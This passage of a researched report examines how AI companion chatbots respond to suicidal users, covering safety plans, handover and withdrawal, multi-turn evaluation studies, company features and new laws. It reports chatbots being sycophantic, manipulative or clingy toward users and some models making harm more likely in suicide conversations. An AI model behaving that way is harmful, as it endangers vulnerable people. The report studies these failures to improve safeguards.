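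### Why a promise to stay alive is a poor substitute

The better reply doesn't ask the woman to promise Leo that she will stay alive. Clinicians once widely used no-suicide contracts, in which a depressed patient agreed not to attempt suicide, or to speak to the clinician first. Research has not shown that these contracts work, and they can do harm. A psychiatrist who has a patient's agreement may feel falsely secure and watch less closely. The patient may feel coerced or angry, or may not admit that suicidal thoughts have returned.

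A promise to a chatbot has the same problems and some of its own. A company might treat the promise as a sign that the crisis is over. The user might hide later suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the companion. An appeal such as "promise me, if you love me" also makes staying alive a test of loyalty to the companion. The Nepali husband used a similar test to get his wife to agree to a pact. Even a well-meant promise stays inside the closed relationship, and it could lose its force if the company changes or removes the companion.

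Some users may feel that a companion's plea kept them alive, like the students who credited Replika with helping to prevent their suicide. A chatbot can reasonably ask someone to wait while they phone a friend. If they agree, it shouldn't assume they are safe or stop looking for help.

A safety plan is a better alternative because, unlike a promise to Leo, it names other people and doesn't depend on the companion. It briefly lists a person's own warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says Claude's users may see a link to a free planning tool from Koko, a nonprofit. The tool takes about five minutes, needs no account and receives nothing from the user's conversations with Claude. It is best to write a plan when feeling steadier, and a plan doesn't replace crisis support.

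### Refusal, redirection, handover and withdrawal

If separation can trigger a crisis, some safety measures may raise the risk they are meant to lower. Depending on the situation, a company can refuse to continue a conversation, redirect it, hand the user over to a person, or gradually withdraw the companion.

| Approach | What the user experiences | Where it fits best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
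| Refusal | The chatbot declines and gives a helpline number | Requests for harmful information | The user feels dismissed and stops confiding |
| Redirection | The conversation continues but turns toward safety and other people | Most signs of suicidal thinking | The replies drift back to the old pattern |
| Warm handover | A person makes contact before the chatbot steps back | Serious or immediate danger | The user fears the police or hospital; too few staff |
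| Gradual withdrawal | Access shrinks over an announced period | A service that is closing or restricting companions | More time with a companion that may be harmful |

A chatbot must refuse to give anyone information that would help them harm themselves, but it can keep talking to the person. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that giving someone a helpline number and ending the conversation falls short of clinical practice. They cite research in which a warm handover, where a health worker connects the patient directly with the next source of care, worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression or anxiety. The finding comes from health services, where a worker can introduce a patient to a colleague, so a chatbot could do the same only if a person were ready to answer.

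Redirection works only if the model can change course. Anthropic tested this by having its models continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately in 91 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 73 percent and the older Opus 4.1 in 36 percent. But in a similar test on conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10 percent of the time. Anthropic hadn't limited this set to conversations with bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that a companion that has spent months agreeing with someone can begin to disagree in an emergency. A different model could take over the replies while the conversation stays open.

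Taking away a companion altogether is a harder decision. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that Setzer became despondent after losing his phone, which his mother later saw as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. It also reports that before Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025, a Berkeley bioethics professor warned that losing access could put some of them at risk of self-harm or suicide, and asked California to issue a public warning.

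Character.AI announced the cutoff on October 29, less than four weeks before it took effect. According to KQED, the company first limited daily chat time and gave young users lists of other forums and mental health resources. The California Department of Public Health's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025), published the day before the cutoff, acknowledged that some young people might feel disruption or uncertainty and pointed families to counseling services and the 988 line.

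Nobody has compared a gradual withdrawal like this with a sudden one, so the only argument for tapering is that it gives people time to prepare. Delay also prolongs any harm the companion is doing. A company that finds a companion encouraging suicide should stop that character at once, but leave a plain assistant in its place and offer contact with a person. For less urgent changes, companies could give notice, let users save their conversations, and avoid cutting off anyone in crisis.

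### How models do in simulated long conversations

The best models now respond well to explicit statements about suicide, even late in a conversation. They do worse when distress is vague or comes out a little at a time. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that involved a clear risk but handled only 86 percent of longer conversations appropriately, so a good score on single messages can mislead. Small failure rates can add up over a conversation. If each reply had an independent 98.6 percent chance of being appropriate, all 20 replies in a conversation would be appropriate only 75 percent of the time (0.986²⁰). This calculation is only an illustration, because real replies aren't independent and the two tests use different standards.

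Archiwaranguprok and colleagues took four models through 2,160 simulated scenarios that ran from early distress to crisis. GPT-5 made harm less likely in 91.9 percent of its replies about suicide. Sao10K Euryale, a community-made model used for role-play and companionship, made harm more likely in 58.7 percent of its replies about suicide.

The models responded better as the crisis became more obvious. Across the study's six conditions, excluding neutral replies, 52.1 percent of replies reduced harm in the first stage and 62.1 percent did so in the third. Yet it would be easiest to bring in a friend or a doctor in the early stage. The odds of a helpful reply were also 23.5 percent lower for elderly simulated users than for other adults. User characteristics explained only a small part of the results, but this gap matters because the people who die in human pacts are often older.

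The simulations by Aquilina and colleagues lasted 16 turns, and the user expressed thoughts of harm in the last four. How quickly the distress rose made little difference, but delusions made a large difference for some models. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, steered the user toward help at least once during those four turns in 66 percent of conversations without a delusion but 22 percent with one. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B steered users toward help more often when a delusion was present.

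Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the most careful test of gradual disclosure in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*. They worked with three community mental health support workers in London and wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as cooking and replying to a friend. They then added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The depressed user, for example, mentioned poor sleep, loss of appetite and avoiding people. The signs appeared either all together in the last message or one at a time at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21.

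Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond in each scenario, from gently suggesting support to putting the person's safety before the task. The table shows how often the final reply at least suggested support and how often it met the workers' standard.

| Model | Suggested support, signs together | Suggested support, signs spread out | Met standard, signs together | Met standard, signs spread out |
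|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% | 68% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100% | 68% | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 57% | 26% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 71% | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 31% | 41% | 3% |

Only one of the support workers lowered their expectations when the signs were spread out, and only in one scenario. Most of the models responded as if the last sign were the only one.

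The low scores may exaggerate the problem somewhat. The test scored only the reply at turn 21, so a model that had raised its concern earlier and moved on would have scored badly. The scripted user also ignored the chatbot's questions. Peart and colleagues tested the models without the standing instructions, memory and separate detectors that the public products use. The judge was a Claude model, and the two Claude models scored best, although one of the researchers rated 80 replies and agreed closely with the judge. None of the scenarios involved a stated plan for suicide, so the results don't contradict GPT-5.5's excellent scores on explicit crises in other tests.

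The conversation was equally long in both versions, so this experiment isolates the effect of spreading the signs out. Length seems to matter too. When Moore and colleagues added hundreds of earlier messages to a conversation, chatbots more often failed to discourage self-harm. Safeguards can therefore weaken because the history is long or because no single message looks serious, and both could happen over months of talking with a companion.

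All these studies rate chatbots' replies, and none measures what happens to a person afterward. Experts also disagree about what makes a reply good. In a study that Peart and colleagues describe, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because they gave different weight to safety, engagement and cultural context. A high score therefore shows only that a reply met one reasonable standard.

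### What the companies do now

Of the four largest services discussed here, ChatGPT does the most to involve another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult choose a friend, relative or caregiver for ChatGPT to alert. That person has a week to accept the invitation. If an automated system later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief message saying that self-harm came up, with advice on how to check in but no excerpts from the chat.

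The feature comes close to a warm handover, and it lets the user choose the person. But the user has to name that contact before the crisis, and someone who confides only in ChatGPT may have nobody to name or may not want anyone to know. The user can also remove the contact at any time, and an hour is too long to wait in an emergency. Parents of teenagers with linked accounts can also get alerts, although outside testers reported receiving none after explicit statements about suicide.

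As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly with a human helper. OpenAI said in 2025 that, to respect users' privacy, it did not refer such cases to the police.

Anthropic and Google direct users to help and let them decide whether to seek it. Under Anthropic's published protocol, a separate detector displays a banner with local helplines, including when fiction centers on suicide or self-harm. The banner then won't appear again for about two hours, according to the company's help page. Jones Bell and Richardson report that a Gemini user in a possible crisis can call, text or chat with a helpline in one touch, and that the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Keeping it visible seems better suited to someone who hesitates and comes back to the idea later. Google has also promised $30 million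 over three years to crisis lines, which will need more staff if chatbots send them more people.

Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude. Common Sense Media found that Claude handled signs of a serious emergency well but often misjudged when to give information, when to listen and when to refer the user to other help. The organization advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support.

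Character.AI has made the largest change to companionship itself by announcing an end to open-ended chats for minors. It said it wanted to set a precedent for teenagers' safety while still letting them create and play, Fortune (2025) reports. Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025) adds that the company introduced age checks, filtered characters and alerts about time spent. The company told #CrisisTalk that it works with Koko and ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of helplines. But the publication's tester had to click several times to reach the resources, a serious obstacle for someone in distress. An age limit also leaves adults with the same companions as before.

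Smaller services differ in how they handle the conversation. CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services* describes a system that scans every user message for self-harm content, then shows crisis resources and either refuses to reply or substitutes a safer answer. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* commits its chatbot, Pi, to acknowledging the user's distress before giving local contacts, and to interrupting conversations that could encourage suicide. Pi's approach is closer to the advice of Saltz and Leibowicz. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves and don't show how reliably either system works.

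### What the law requires

California and New York have laws on companion chatbots, and both focus on what happens after a user expresses suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, passed in October 2025, bars companies from offering companion chatbots without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. Companies must also tell minors they are talking to an AI, remind them periodically to take a break, and prevent sexually explicit output, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026). New York has required companies since November 2025 to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer users to crisis services, according to Peart and colleagues.

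Which chatbots these laws cover depends on how they define a companion, since many people become attached to general assistants. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that an industry group opposing a later California bill called the state's definition too broad and preferred New York's.

China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that would require a human to take over the conversation if a user explicitly raised suicide, and to contact a guardian or another designated person. Saltz and Leibowicz listed Chinese rules on self-harm as proposals in early 2026. Human takeover would bring an outsider into a closed relationship more directly than a banner does. It would also give users a strong reason to hide what they are thinking, particularly if the guardian is part of the problem.

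The EU's AI Act has no specific rule on how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user. It requires companies to make clear that people are dealing with an AI, and it bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. A companion chatbot that pleaded with a vulnerable user not to leave might fall under that ban if such harm followed or was likely.

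Peart and colleagues object that the California and New York laws miss distress that comes out indirectly or over time. The laws also miss most of the factors proposed for human pacts. Neither state's crisis rules apply when a companion criticizes a user's friends, claims to need the user, or becomes the only one who knows a secret, unless the user also expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Neither law requires notice or support when a company withdraws a companion. Talk of reunion is a borderline case, because a company could argue that a phrase about coming home isn't suicide content.

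California's public health department will review companies' data on their protocols and on how often their chatbots refer users to crisis services. Regulators can't tell from a count of referrals whether anyone called, or whether the chatbot's next message drew the user back into the story. They could learn more by asking companies for anonymous figures on what their chatbots wrote after each referral.
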